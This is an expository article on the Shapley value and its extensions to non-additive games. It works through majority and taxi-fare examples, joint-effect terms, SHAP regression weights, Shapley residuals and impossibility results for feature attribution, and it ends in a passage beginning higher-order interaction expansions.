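# Non-linear generalisations of the Shapley value for systems whose effects do not add up

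## The Shapley value and the different meanings of "additive"

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a group's joint outcome among its members. It comes from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can achieve together, and Lloyd Shapley proposed it in the early 1950s. Economists use it to share costs and to measure the power of parties in a parliament. More recently, machine-learning researchers have used it to work out which inputs mattered for a model's prediction. In all these uses, each member gets one number, and the numbers sum to the outcome of the whole group.

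Adding up separate contributions describes some systems only crudely. Two backup generators on the same line are worth little more than one, and a lock and its key are useless apart. Researchers have proposed many extensions of the Shapley value for systems whose parts back each other up, multiply each other's effects or matter only together. They often call these extensions "non-linear" or "non-additive", but those words cover several different ideas, and switching between them causes a fair amount of confusion in the literature.

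### Players, coalitions and worth

A cooperative game has a set N of n players. A player is any part of a system that can be present or absent, such as a person, a company, a machine component or an input to a model. A coalition is a set of players that are present together, and the worth function v gives the outcome v(S) when exactly the players in the coalition S are present. The empty coalition usually has a worth of 0. The players do not make moves or have strategies. In the encyclopedia article *Cooperative Games*, Serrano (2007) takes what each coalition can achieve as given and asks what each player should receive.

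When player i joins a coalition S, the coalition's worth changes by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). This is the marginal contribution of i to S, and it can differ from one coalition to the next. If each player's marginal contribution is the same for every coalition, the worth of a coalition is the sum of its members' fixed amounts. The game is then additive, and the obvious division gives each player their own amount.

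Two three-player games serve as examples from here on. In the majority game, any two or more players produce 1 and fewer than two produce 0. Serrano presents it as a vote in which two of three members can carry the decision. The taxi game is common in teaching material, including *Shapley Value*, a page in the manual of the game-theory software library coopgt. Three riders on the same route would pay 6, 12 and 42 if each travelled alone. A shared cab drives to the furthest stop, so a coalition's worth, which here is a cost, is the highest fare among its members. Riders 1 and 2 together cost 12, and any group that includes rider 3 costs 42.

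Neither game is additive. In the majority game, a player adds 0 when no one else has joined, 1 when one other player has, and 0 when two have. Rider 2 adds 12 if the cab is empty, 6 if only rider 1 is aboard, and 0 if rider 3 is aboard.

### Averaging over orders of arrival

Shapley's way out is to average. Let the players arrive one at a time, credit each of them with the marginal contribution they make on arrival, and take the mean over all n! possible orders:

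φ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ over all orders of [ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ]

Here P is the set of players who arrived before i. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) described the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". The calculation for the taxi game fits in a small table.

| Order of arrival | Rider 1 adds | Rider 2 adds | Rider 3 adds |
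|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 6 | 30 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 6 | 0 | 36 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 12 | 30 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 12 | 30 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 0 | 42 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 0 | 42 |
| Average | 2 | 5 | 35 |

So the riders pay 2, 5 and 35. *Chapter 16 Cooperative games*, a set of lecture notes, goes through the same six orders and compares the result with an equal split of 14 each, under which riders 1 and 2 would pay more than if they travelled alone. In the majority game, only the second player to arrive changes the coalition's value. Each player comes second in a third of the orders, so each gets 1/3.

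Many orders put the same people ahead of player i, so one can group them and sum over coalitions instead:

φ(i) = Σ over coalitions S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three players, it is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one other player, and 1/3 for the coalition of both others. Every coalition size gets the same total weight. The sum is short for three players but becomes infeasible to compute in full as players are added. Svitek, Winnewisser and colleagues point out in *Why Shapley Value and Its Generalizations Are Effective in Economics and Finance* that 300 players have more possible coalitions than the universe has particles.

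### The axioms

Why this average and not some other division? Shapley listed properties that a fair division ought to have and proved that only one rule has them all. The lists vary a little between texts. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* gives Shapley's original three, with the first doing the work of two, but most modern authors use four:

- Efficiency: the scores sum to the worth of all players together. The shares 2, 5 and 35 sum to 42, the fare on the meter.
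- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same score, as the three voters in the majority game do.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets 0. In one of Serrano's parliaments a party with 90 of the 100 seats decides everything, and the five parties with 2 seats each score 0.
- Linearity: the scores of a weighted sum of games are the same weighted sum of their scores. If the three riders share a cab on Monday and again on Tuesday, it makes no difference whether they settle up daily or once for both days.

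In the taxi game, these axioms determine each rider's share without any averaging. The ride splits into three stretches. The first costs 6 and all three riders need it, so by efficiency and symmetry each pays 2. The second costs another 6. Rider 1 has already got out and is a null player there, so the other two pay 3 each. The last costs 30, and rider 3 pays all of it because only rider 3 is still in the taxi. By linearity, each rider's total is the sum of their shares of the three stretches, which is 2 for rider 1, 2 + 3 = 5 for rider 2, and 2 + 3 + 30 = 35 for rider 3.

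That argument relies heavily on linearity, which is also the hardest of the four axioms to defend as a matter of fairness. Serrano thinks it has less normative content than the others and regards it as a mathematical property that simplifies the computation. Svitek and colleagues raise a more practical worry about what a sum of games would mean. If v(S) is the probability that a classifier gets the right answer from the inputs in S alone, adding two such probabilities makes no sense. They reply that one can add the gains that a higher success rate brings. Pooling two test sets would also work, since the accuracy on the pooled set is a weighted average of the two accuracies.

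Dropping additivity and keeping the other axioms allows other rules. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, note that for any two of symmetry, null player and additivity, there is another division that satisfies those two and breaks the third. Linearity can follow from other axioms, though. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, replaced both linearity and the null-player axiom with a monotonicity condition. In Serrano's version of the condition, a player whose marginal contributions are the same in two games must get the same score in both. Only the Shapley value satisfies this condition together with efficiency and symmetry, so the rule must be linear even though linearity isn't assumed. Any efficient and symmetric rule that is not linear must therefore let a player's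 score depend on something besides that player's own marginal contributions.

### Joint-effect terms

A second way to keep the books is to assign worth to groups first and worry about individuals afterwards. A single player's term is what the player produces alone. A pair's term is what the pair produces beyond its two members' terms, so w({i, j}) = v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}). For a triple, subtract the terms of all its pairs and all its single members, and so on upwards. Written out in terms of worths, this is a sum by inclusion and exclusion:

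w(T) = Σ over all S ⊆ T of (−1)^(|T| − |S|) × v(S)

The number w(T) is the joint-effect term of T, the part of its worth that the smaller coalitions inside it do not account for. It is also called the Harsanyi dividend or the Möbius coefficient. A coalition's worth is the sum of the terms of all the coalitions inside it, including its own, so converting worths to terms loses no information.

| Coalition | Majority: worth | Majority: joint-effect term | Taxi: worth | Taxi: joint-effect term |
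|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| {2} | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| {3} | 0 | 0 | 42 | 42 |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 1 | 12 | −6 |
| {1, 3} | 1 | 1 | 42 | −6 |
| {2, 3} | 1 | 1 | 42 | −12 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1 | −2 | 42 | 6 |

The triple term in the majority game is −2 because the three pairs have terms of 1 each, which add up to 3, while the full group produces only 1. It does not mean that the three players get in each other's way. In the taxi game, each pair saves the smaller of its two fares by sharing, so its term is minus that fare. The three pairs' savings add up to 6 more than the full group saves, and the triple term corrects for the difference.

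The Shapley value divides every joint-effect term equally among the members of its group:

φ(i) = Σ over all groups T that contain i of w(T) / |T|

In a random order of arrival, the term of a group T enters the total when the last member of T arrives. Each member is equally likely to be last, so the Shapley value splits the term equally among them. In the majority game, each player gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 2/3 = 1/3. In the taxi game, rider 1 pays 6 − 3 − 3 + 2 = 2, rider 2 pays 12 − 3 − 6 + 2 = 5, and rider 3 pays 42 − 3 − 6 + 2 = 35.

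If a unit of worth appears only when all members of a group T are present, the members are interchangeable, so symmetry requires an equal split. Shapley's original proof, part of which Svitek and colleagues reuse, breaks every game into such all-or-nothing games. An equal split seems less obvious when the members differ in other respects. Riders 2 and 3 each get half of the 12 they save together, though one would have paid 12 alone and the other 42. Several alternatives to the Shapley value therefore divide the terms in other proportions.

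### Turning a machine, a dataset or a model into a game

The players need not be people. Svitek and colleagues treat the components of an unreliable system as players, with v(S) as the system's productivity when only the components in S still work. The parts of a neural network can also be players, with the parts outside S switched off. For training data, each player is an example or a batch, and v(S) might be the test accuracy of a model trained on S alone. In a regression, each predictor can be a player, and v(S) can be the share of variance that the model explains when refitted on S alone. Kumar and colleagues date that use to 1987.

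The inputs to a single prediction are harder to remove, because most models cannot run with an input missing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), describes three common ways to replace the missing input. The analyst can use a fixed reference value such as zero, average the prediction over reference values drawn without regard to the inputs that are present, or average it over the values that occur alongside those inputs. The two averages agree only when the inputs are statistically independent.

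The choice of how to fill in absent inputs can create or remove joint effects. *Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) discusses a model f = x1 + x3 with a third input, x2, which the model ignores but which always equals x3 in the data. Suppose that x1 and x3 are independent coin flips, 0 or 1, and that the analyst wants to explain the prediction 2 at the point (1, 1, 1), where the average prediction is 1. If absent inputs take values drawn independently of the others, the game is additive, and x1 and x3 score 1/2 each while x2 scores 0. If absent inputs instead follow the data, knowing x2 is as good as knowing x3. Either one raises the expected prediction by 1/2, and so do both together. This redundancy gives the pair a joint-effect term of −1/2, so the game is no longer additive, and x2 and x3 score 1/4 each. Kumar and colleagues make the related complaint that counting such a duplicate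 as a separate player can also change the scores of the other inputs.

### Three things that people call additive

A system is additive when the worth of every coalition is a sum of fixed amounts, one for each member, so every joint-effect term for two or more players is zero. Whether this holds depends on the system and on the worth function the analyst has chosen for it.

A summary of a system can also be additive, whether or not the system is. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the popular method SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). It defines an additive feature attribution as an explanation of the form g(z) = φ0 + φ1 z1 + … + φn zn, where zi is 1 if input i is present and 0 if it is absent. The "additive" in the name describes g and puts no condition on the model. One can write such a formula for any game, and the Shapley scores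 are the coefficients that fit best under a particular weighting of the coalitions. The best fit may still be poor. In the majority game, for example, the formula predicts 2/3 for a pair that produces 1.

"Additive" can also describe the scoring rule, the procedure that turns a game into scores. *The Explanation Game* (2019) defines a scoring rule as linear if, whenever v = αu + βw for games u and w, the scores of v are α times the scores of u plus β times the scores of w. Many authors call this axiom "additivity". It relates the scores of different games and does not restrict how players combine within any one game.

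Another example from Sivill and Flach involves all three meanings. Their model is f = x1 + 2·x2·x3, at the point (1, 1, 1), with independent inputs that average 0. The game has a single term of 1 for x1 and a pair term of 2 for x2 and x3, so it is not additive. The Shapley value, a linear rule, splits the pair term equally between x2 and x3, so each of the three inputs gets a score of 1. This additive summary is the same one that the plain sum x1 + x2 + x3 would produce.

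The literature uses "additive" inconsistently. *SHAP-XRT* (2022) gives the name "Additivity" to the efficiency axiom and lists linearity separately. *Feature Importance* (2023) objects that another axiom, also not linearity, requires importance to be additive, when interactions between inputs might well make it non-additive. *Beyond Additivity* (She, 2025) says that the Shapley framework assumes an additive worth function. Taken literally, that is wrong, because Shapley's theorem covers every game in which the empty coalition is worth 0. Voting, one of the oldest uses of the value, is far from additive. In another of Serrano's parliaments, two parties have 48 seats each and four have one seat each. The Shapley value gives 0.3 to each large party and 0.1 to each small one, which is useful to know and hard to guess from the seat counts.

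She's claim makes more sense as a claim about how people read the scores. She treats the worth of each coalition as a noisy measurement whose expected value is the sum of its members' true scores. Additivity is an assumption of that statistical model, and a winner-takes-all outcome like the taxi fare violates it badly. Users have reason to worry about this if they want the scores to predict what a coalition will do, but not if they only want to divide a bill.

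### What "non-linear" can mean

The phrase "non-linear generalisation" has the same trouble. One common meaning is a summary with products in it. Let mi be 1 if player i is in the coalition and 0 otherwise. An additive summary is a linear function of these membership indicators, and the obvious way to improve it is to add terms such as m1·m2, which count only when both players are present. With all products allowed, the majority game is exactly

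v = m1·m2 + m1·m3 + m2·m3 − 2·m1·m2·m3

and the coefficients are the joint-effect terms from the table. Interaction indices, the rules that score groups as well as single players, belong here. The summary is non-linear in the indicators, but the rule that computes its coefficients usually stays linear in the game. Svitek and colleagues, who propose summaries with products of up to k indicators, even keep additivity as one of the conditions that single out their rule.

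She's proposal instead keeps one score per player, with no separate terms for groups, and changes the scale of the outcome. For example, if two players produce 3 and 4 alone and 5 together, their outcomes are not additive, but the squares of those outcomes are, since 9 + 16 = 25. In general, She looks for an increasing function T such that T(v(S)) is close to the sum of T(score) over the members of S, and calls such a framework "T-additive". When T is a high power, the combined worth comes close to the largest single contribution, as in the taxi game.

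The scoring rule itself may also fail to be linear in the game. A simple example, which many people would call fair, is to split the cab fare in proportion to what each rider would have paid alone. The solo fares sum to 60 and the shared ride costs 42, so everyone pays 70% of their solo fare, which comes to 4.2, 8.4 and 29.4. If the same rule is applied separately to the three stretches of the ride and the results are added up, the riders pay 2, 5 and 35, so their shares depend on whether the driver writes one bill or three. The rule also violates the condition in Young's theorem that a player's share depends only on that player's marginal contributions. Suppose rider 3 moves further out and her solo fare rises from 42 to 100. Rider 1 still adds 6 to an empty cab and nothing to an occupied one, so his Shapley share stays at 2, but his proportional share rises from 4.2 to about 5.1. In the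 majority game, every player alone is worth 0, so the proportional rule gives no answer.

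## What an additive summary of a non-additive system loses

Adding up the Shapley scores of a coalition's members gives an estimate of what that coalition would produce, but the estimate is poor for the pairs in the majority game. No other set of three scores would remove the error, because the game itself is not additive. Under a certain weighting of the coalitions, the Shapley scores already have the smallest error of all additive estimates that are exact for the full group.

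### The closest additive game

Give each player i a number a(i), on the condition that the numbers add up to the worth of the full group. For any smaller coalition S, the error is v(S) minus the sum of its members' numbers. Square the errors, multiply each by a weight that depends only on the coalition's size, and look for the numbers that make the total as small as possible. With the right weights, the answer is the Shapley value. Game theorists knew this by the 1980s, and Lundberg and Lee used it for Kernel SHAP, a method that estimates the scores by weighted linear regression. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* gives their weight for a coalition of s players, where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size (*L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) is itself about faster estimates):

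weight(s) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

The formula divides by zero for the empty and the full coalition, so their weight is infinite and the guess has to be exact there. With three players, each player alone and each pair has a weight of 1/3. With ten players, each player alone has a weight of 0.1, while each coalition of five has about 0.0014, which is 70 times less. The 252 coalitions of five have a total weight of 0.36, still less than the total of 1 for the ten single players.

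To see where these weights come from, take the best-fitting numbers and move a tiny amount from player i to player j. The guess stays the same for every coalition that has both players or neither, so only the coalitions with exactly one of them matter. At the best fit, the move cannot reduce the error. The weighted errors of the coalitions with i but not j must therefore add up to the same total as those of the coalitions with j but not i. Match each coalition S ∪ {i} with S ∪ {j}, where S contains neither player, and the condition becomes

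a(i) − a(j) = weighted average over all such S of [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) ]

Subtracting one player's Shapley formula from another's gives an average of the same differences, in which every size of S from 0 to n − 2 has the same total weight. Since C(n − 2, s − 1) coalitions of size s contain i but not j, each must have a weight proportional to 1/C(n − 2, s − 1), which is the weight above up to a constant factor. The gaps between the fitted numbers therefore equal the gaps between the Shapley scores, and both sets of numbers have the same sum, so they are identical. In the taxi game, rider 2 costs 6 more than rider 1 if the cab is otherwise empty and the same as rider 1 if rider 3 is aboard. The average gap is 3, which is the difference between their shares of 5 and 2.

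| Coalition | Majority: worth | Majority: guess | Majority: error | Taxi: worth | Taxi: guess | Taxi: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| {2} | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| {3} | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 | 42 | 35 | 7 |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| {1, 3} | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 42 | 37 | 5 |
| {2, 3} | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 42 | 40 | 2 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1 | 1 | 0 | 42 | 42 | 0 |

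In the majority game, the guess is off by 1/3 for each player alone and for each pair. If the guess may also be wrong for the full group, a score of 2/5 for each player lowers the sum of squared errors over the six smaller coalitions slightly, from 0.67 to 0.60, but the scores then add up to 1.2 when the group produces only 1.

The choice of weights affects the scores unless the game is additive, in which case the right scores fit every coalition exactly. In the taxi game, the best fit would be 0, 6 and 36 if the fit counted only single riders, and 4, 4 and 34 if it counted only pairs. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compares the Shapley weights with those of LIME, which also fits a linear model around a prediction but uses exponential weights. The two weightings divided non-linear effects among the inputs quite differently.

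In *Why Shapley Value and Its Variants Are Useful in Machine Learning*, Bokati, Kosheleva and colleagues look for the one number closest to all of a player's marginal contributions, with weights that depend on coalition size. The solution is a weighted average of those contributions, and they derive it without the linearity axiom, which they consider unnatural for classifiers. Their argument does not determine the weights. Equal weights for all coalitions give the Banzhaf value, which assigns 1/2 to each player in the majority game, so the values do not add up to 1. Their version does make clear what a single score replaces, since a voter in the majority game adds either 0 or 1 to a coalition and never 1/3, the voter's Shapley value.

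This misfit is different from sampling error, though the two are easy to confuse. For large games, analysts estimate the scores from a sample of coalitions, and *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) added confidence intervals and an automatic choice of sample size. More samples bring the estimates closer to the true Shapley values but don't reduce the gap between those values and the worths of the coalitions, so an analyst can have very narrow intervals around scores that describe the system badly.

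### How much disappears

If the empty coalition is worth 0, a game with n players is defined by 2^n − 1 numbers, one for each non-empty coalition. The Shapley value reduces these to n scores, so the game can vary in the remaining 2^n − 1 − n dimensions without changing the scores. That is 4 of 7 dimensions for three players and 1,013 of 1,023 for ten.

Joint-effect terms give a simple description of these dimensions. For any group T of two or more players, there is a game in which the group has a joint-effect term of 1, each member has an individual term of −1/|T|, and all other terms are 0. Each member's equal share of the 1 cancels the negative term, so every player scores 0. There are 2^n − 1 − n such games, one for each group of two or more players. Adding any of them to another game, in any amount, changes the worths but not the scores.

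Three very different games can therefore have the same scores:

| Number of players present | Majority game | Additive game | All-or-nothing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley score of each player | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Suppose the players are generators and one of them fails. In the majority game, output doesn't change, because the other two can carry the load. In the additive game it falls by a third, and in the all-or-nothing game it falls to zero. An operator who sees only the scores can't tell which of these to expect.

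Any other continuous scoring rule also has to give some different games the same scores, because it reduces 1,023 freely varying numbers to ten. The choice of rule only affects which games share scores. The number of lost dimensions doesn't measure how far real systems stray from additivity. A ten-player game could depart from its additive summary in 1,013 dimensions, but it may barely do so in any of them.

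### Effects that multiply or cancel

A model that multiplies its inputs is far from additive. Kumar and colleagues consider f = x1·x2·…·xd, where the inputs are independent and average 0. If any input is absent, its average of 0 makes the expected prediction 0, so every coalition except the full one is worth 0. This is the all-or-nothing game again, and every input gets the same score, f(x)/d, even when their values differ. At the point (1, 2, 10), for instance, the prediction is 20 and all three inputs score 6.67.

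The equal split is a defensible way to divide credit, since the whole product depends on every factor, but it is useless for deciding how to change the prediction. Raising the 1 to 2 adds 20, while raising the 10 to 11 adds only 2. The equal split also depends on the inputs averaging 0. For a product of two independent inputs that average 1, the scores at the point (2, 10) are 5.5 and 13.5.

To show how little the equal split conveys, Kumar and colleagues invent a crude rule that scores inputs with no effect at 0 and divides the total equally among the others. In a linear model, every input that matters would get the same score, however large its coefficient. The rule satisfies symmetry and the null-player axiom, and only linearity excludes it. They argue that Shapley scores are as uninformative about non-additive models as this rule is about linear ones. That seems right for products of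 centred inputs, but it is too strong as a claim about all non-additive models. In the taxi game, the Shapley scores rank the riders correctly and come fairly close to the worths.

Joint effects can also leave an input with a score of 0 even when it changes the outcome. *Shapley Residuals* (2021), a later paper by the same four researchers (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues) on the limits of Shapley scores, gives the example of an admissions model f = g + d − 2gd. Here g is −1 for men and 1 for other applicants, d is 1 for one department and −1 for the other, and applicants get in if f is above 0. A woman who applies to the department with d = 1 gets f = 0 and is rejected, while a man who applies there gets f = 2 and is admitted. If the inputs are independent and each averages 0, gender and department both score 0 for the woman's rejection. Knowing her gender raises the expected output by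 1 if the department is unknown and lowers it by 1 if the department is known, so the average is 0.

### Measuring the misfit

They propose reporting a residual next to each score. The game can be drawn as a cube with a coalition at each corner and an edge wherever one player joins. For player i, the method assigns i's marginal contribution to each edge where i joins, and 0 to every other edge. If i adds the same amount to every coalition, some function on the corners has exactly these differences along the edges. If not, the method takes the function whose differences are closest to the edge values in the least-squares sense, starting from 0 at the empty coalition. Stern and Tettenhorst proved in 2019 that the value of this function at the full coalition is i's Shapley score. The residual is the edge values minus the function's differences. It is zero for player i only if i's marginal contribution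 never varies, and zero for all players only if the game is additive.

With two players, the length of each player's residual is half the absolute value of their joint-effect term. In the admissions example, gender and department both have a score of 0, but their joint-effect term is −2, so each has a residual of length 1. Residuals also distinguish the three games with equal scores. As a fraction of the length of a player's list of marginal contributions, the residual's length is 0 in the additive game, about 0.58 in the majority game and about 0.65 in the all-or-nothing game.

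A group of players can have a residual too. In the earlier example f = x1 + 2·x2·x3, x1 has a residual of zero at the point (1, 1, 1), while x2 and x3 each have a nonzero residual. The pair {x2, x3} has a residual of zero, so these two inputs interact only with each other.

Residuals also capture joint effects that come from the data. Kumar and colleagues take the linear model f = x1 + 3·x2 at the point (1, 1), where the inputs are standardised and have correlation α, and average over absent inputs conditional on the present ones. The scores for x1 and x2 are 1 + α and 3 − α, and both residuals have length 2α. When the inputs are uncorrelated, the scores equal the coefficients and the residuals are zero. As the correlation approaches 1, both scores approach 2, although changing x2 still changes the output three times as much as changing x1 by the same amount.

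For an experiment on real data, they trained a small decision tree to predict from the light level and the hour whether an office was occupied. The dataset has 20,560 records, and the tree was very accurate, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.991 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). They then computed exact scores and residuals for 1,000 test records. Records with a light level of about 320 had light scores near zero and large residuals. At 10 o'clock, such a record gives this game:

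| What is known | Expected probability of occupancy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.24 |
| Light is 320 | 0.40 |
| Hour is 10 | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.01 |

Light adds 0.16 if the hour is unknown and takes away 0.24 if it is known, which averages to −0.04. A reader who saw only that score would probably ignore the light sensor, but with the hour known it moves the prediction from 0.25 to 0.01. (The text of the paper puts the final prediction at 0.25, but only 0.01 fits the differences in its diagram.)

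Computing exact residuals requires the worth of every coalition, which limits them to about 20 or 30 players. Kumar and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested whether people make better decisions when they see residuals. A large residual is a sign that a score is unreliable, but the user can't learn from it what would happen instead.

R² measures how well the guesses fit the whole game. It is the share of the variation in worths that the guesses account for, so 1 means a perfect fit. Over the six coalitions between the empty and the full one, weighted equally, R² is 0.89 for the taxi game and 0.56 for the majority game.

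Recent studies report this kind of figure for real systems, though often for summaries that already include scores for groups. *HyperSHAP* (2025) uses an R² with the Shapley weights for games about hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training a model. Those games contained joint effects of larger groups, but summaries that scored only small groups mostly reached a very high R². A single isolated effect of a large group would have lowered R² much more. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) measures the fit for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. For each of 30 image and text inputs, the researchers estimated scores for single parts and pairs, then compared the resulting predictions with the model's output on 1,000 sampled coalitions. An analyst could usefully run the same check on plain Shapley scores. Even when R² is high, the error may be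 large for the one coalition that matters for a decision, because R² averages over coalitions.

For regression, she took the R² of a regression on each subset of predictors as that subset's worth (here R² measures how well the regression fits the data, not how well scores fit a game). These worths were far from additive when predictors were strongly correlated or when some were irrelevant. Correlation has this effect because correlated predictors partly repeat each other. The effect of irrelevant predictors is harder to explain, because in a linear regression with unlimited data, a predictor that is irrelevant and independent of the others adds 0 to the worth of every subset, which cannot make an additive game non-additive.

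### Scores as a guide to small changes

An additive summary can mislead even when there are no joint effects. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with a single input, f = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a standard normal distribution. The average prediction is 0, and a person with x = 1 gets a prediction of 2, so the input scores 2. This prediction is already the maximum, but the person might conclude from the score that raising x further would help. A game with one player is always additive, so the summary fits this game exactly. The score is the difference between this person's prediction and the average, so it doesn't show how a small change in x would affect the prediction.

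The same mismatch underlies the theorems in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), which studies scoring methods that are "complete" and "linear". Complete means efficient, meaning that the scores sum to the prediction minus the average prediction over a baseline. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. This condition has little to do with the linearity axiom for games. SHAP meets both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from the baseline to the example.

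The theorems assume that the baseline includes some points outside the neighbourhood of the example that the user cares about. They also assume that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size are rich enough.

Suppose a user sees only the scores and has to decide whether the output rises or falls as a certain input increases. The user may apply any rule, including a random one. The rule's sensitivity is its probability of correctly answering "falls" on the falling model where it does worst. Its specificity is the corresponding probability for "rises". By the main theorem, these two numbers add up to at most 1, which a user can achieve by ignoring the scores and flipping a coin. The result also holds for other pairs of behaviours, such as "the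 output reacts to this input" and "it does not".

In a rich class of models, an input's Shapley score gives no information about whether the output is rising or falling at the example, even when the model has only one input. Suppose the output is 5 and rising at the example, and the baseline is a single distant point. By efficiency, the score is 5 minus the output at the baseline, so it is 3 if that output is 2 and −4 if it is 9. The slope at the example is the same in both cases. The class also contains models that have the same two scores but whose output is falling at the example. Adding terms for pairs and larger groups of inputs would not fix the problem, because a model with one input has no such groups.

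The theorem covers the worst case over all models in the class. Trained networks are not arbitrary, so a rule that fails on some strange model could still work on most real ones. In one of two responses to this objection, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate the average failure rate for a simple family of polynomials, f = a·x^n − x with a normally distributed a, at the point x = 1. For suitable baselines, the sign of the score differs from the sign of the slope more than a quarter but less than half of the time.

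They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and scored 20 test examples. They then varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked the output. They tested whether the scores could be used to tell if raising an input would raise the output, and to spot inputs to which the model was unusually sensitive. In almost all cases, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing. Simple gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, which makes sense because both are based on the model's behaviour near the example. On images, every method was close to chance.

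They recommend testing the model directly. Suppose a user wants to know whether changing ten pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%, and the output can't change faster than the pixels do. They calculate that about 20,000 evaluations of the model would detect this over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. That is a lot of computation for one question, but unlike the Shapley scores, the answer comes with a guarantee.

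### Dividing credit without predicting

Shapley designed his value to divide a total, but all these criticisms treat the scores as predictions. A division does not have to predict what a smaller group would have produced. Riders 1 and 2 pay 7 between them, while a cab for just the two of them would have cost 12. The bill is still correct, because the difference of 5 is what they save by sharing with rider 3.

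Some people apply the Shapley value to non-additive quantities for exactly this reason. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the "Why"*, use it to explain why a business figure has changed. In their main example, a company has two data centres and watches the share of requests that succeed:

| | Successes at 10:00 | Requests at 10:00 | Successes at 10:01 | Requests at 10:01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
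| Data centre 1 | 40 | 50 | 45 | 50 |
| Data centre 2 | 10 | 20 | 55 | 100 |
| Total | 50 | 70 | 100 | 150 |

The success rate rises in both data centres, from 80% to 90% in the first and from 50% to 55% in the second. The overall rate still falls, from 71.4% to 66.7%, because the weaker data centre now handles most of the traffic. An analyst who looks at each data centre separately will not find the cause.

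Zhou and colleagues treat each count in each data centre as a player. A player is present if its count has the new value and absent if it has the old one. Working through the coalitions gives data centre 1 a score of +5.2 percentage points, all of it from extra successes. In data centre 2, the extra successes score +47.1 and the extra requests −57.1, for a total of −10.0. The scores add up to the fall of 4.8 points, which the method attributes to the growth in traffic at data centre 2.

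A ratio is not additive, so these scores would be poor guesses at what happens when only some of the counts change. The analyst doesn't need such guesses, because all the changes have already happened. But the scores also depend on some impossible coalitions. If the successes in data centre 2 rise to 55 while its requests stay at 20, the company has 95 successes from 70 requests, a success rate of 136%. The scores of +47.1 and −57.1 are so large partly because of such cases, so the total of −10.0 for data centre 2 is probably more useful.

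Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, object to how the Shapley value divides joint effects even when the scores are not used for prediction. They want to explain how changing several inputs together turns a refused loan into an approved one. The Shapley value splits a joint effect equally among the inputs involved, whether an input triggers the effect early in the transition or benefits from it only after the others have changed. The scores therefore omit this difference, though people can disagree about whether it matters for fairness.

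So the misfit does little harm when someone wants to share out a bill or break down a change that has already happened. It matters more to an engineer deciding which generator can go offline, or to anyone choosing which parts to keep, because redundant parts share the credit and their scores don't show the effect of removing one. It also matters to rejected applicants who want to know what to change, because a score doesn't measure how the output would change with an input.

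In practice, people don't keep these uses separate. Kumar and colleagues cite interviews and a survey by Kaur and others, in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP output represents and still used it to judge whether a model was ready for deployment. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a medical example in which researchers studying the eligibility rules of cancer trials took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival. But a rule could also score near zero if it helps in combination with some rules and does harm in combination with others. To distinguish these cases, the researchers would have to look at how the hazard ratio changes when they drop the rule from several combinations.

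## Adding terms for pairs and larger groups

When scores for single players describe a game badly, an analyst can add scores for pairs, then triples, and so on until the description is good enough. The estimate for a coalition is the sum of the scores of all the players and groups inside it. Most researchers agree on this format but not on how to calculate the scores. In the majority game, for example, one well-known rule gives all the credit to the pairs, while two others give it all to the single players.

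### Cutting the expansion at order k

In terms of the membership indicators mi (1 if player i is present, 0 if not), an expansion of order k has the form

estimate = Σ ci·mi + Σ cij·mi·mj + … , with products of at most k indicators

Order 1 is the additive summary, and order n is the exact formula, with the joint-effect terms as coefficients. There are no squared terms because mi² = mi.

Svitek and colleagues use three applications to argue for going beyond order 1. Companies merge and researchers team up because they hope to achieve more together than separately, and an additive formula has no term for that surplus. The third is their system of unreliable components, where an engineer may have to decide what to repair first.

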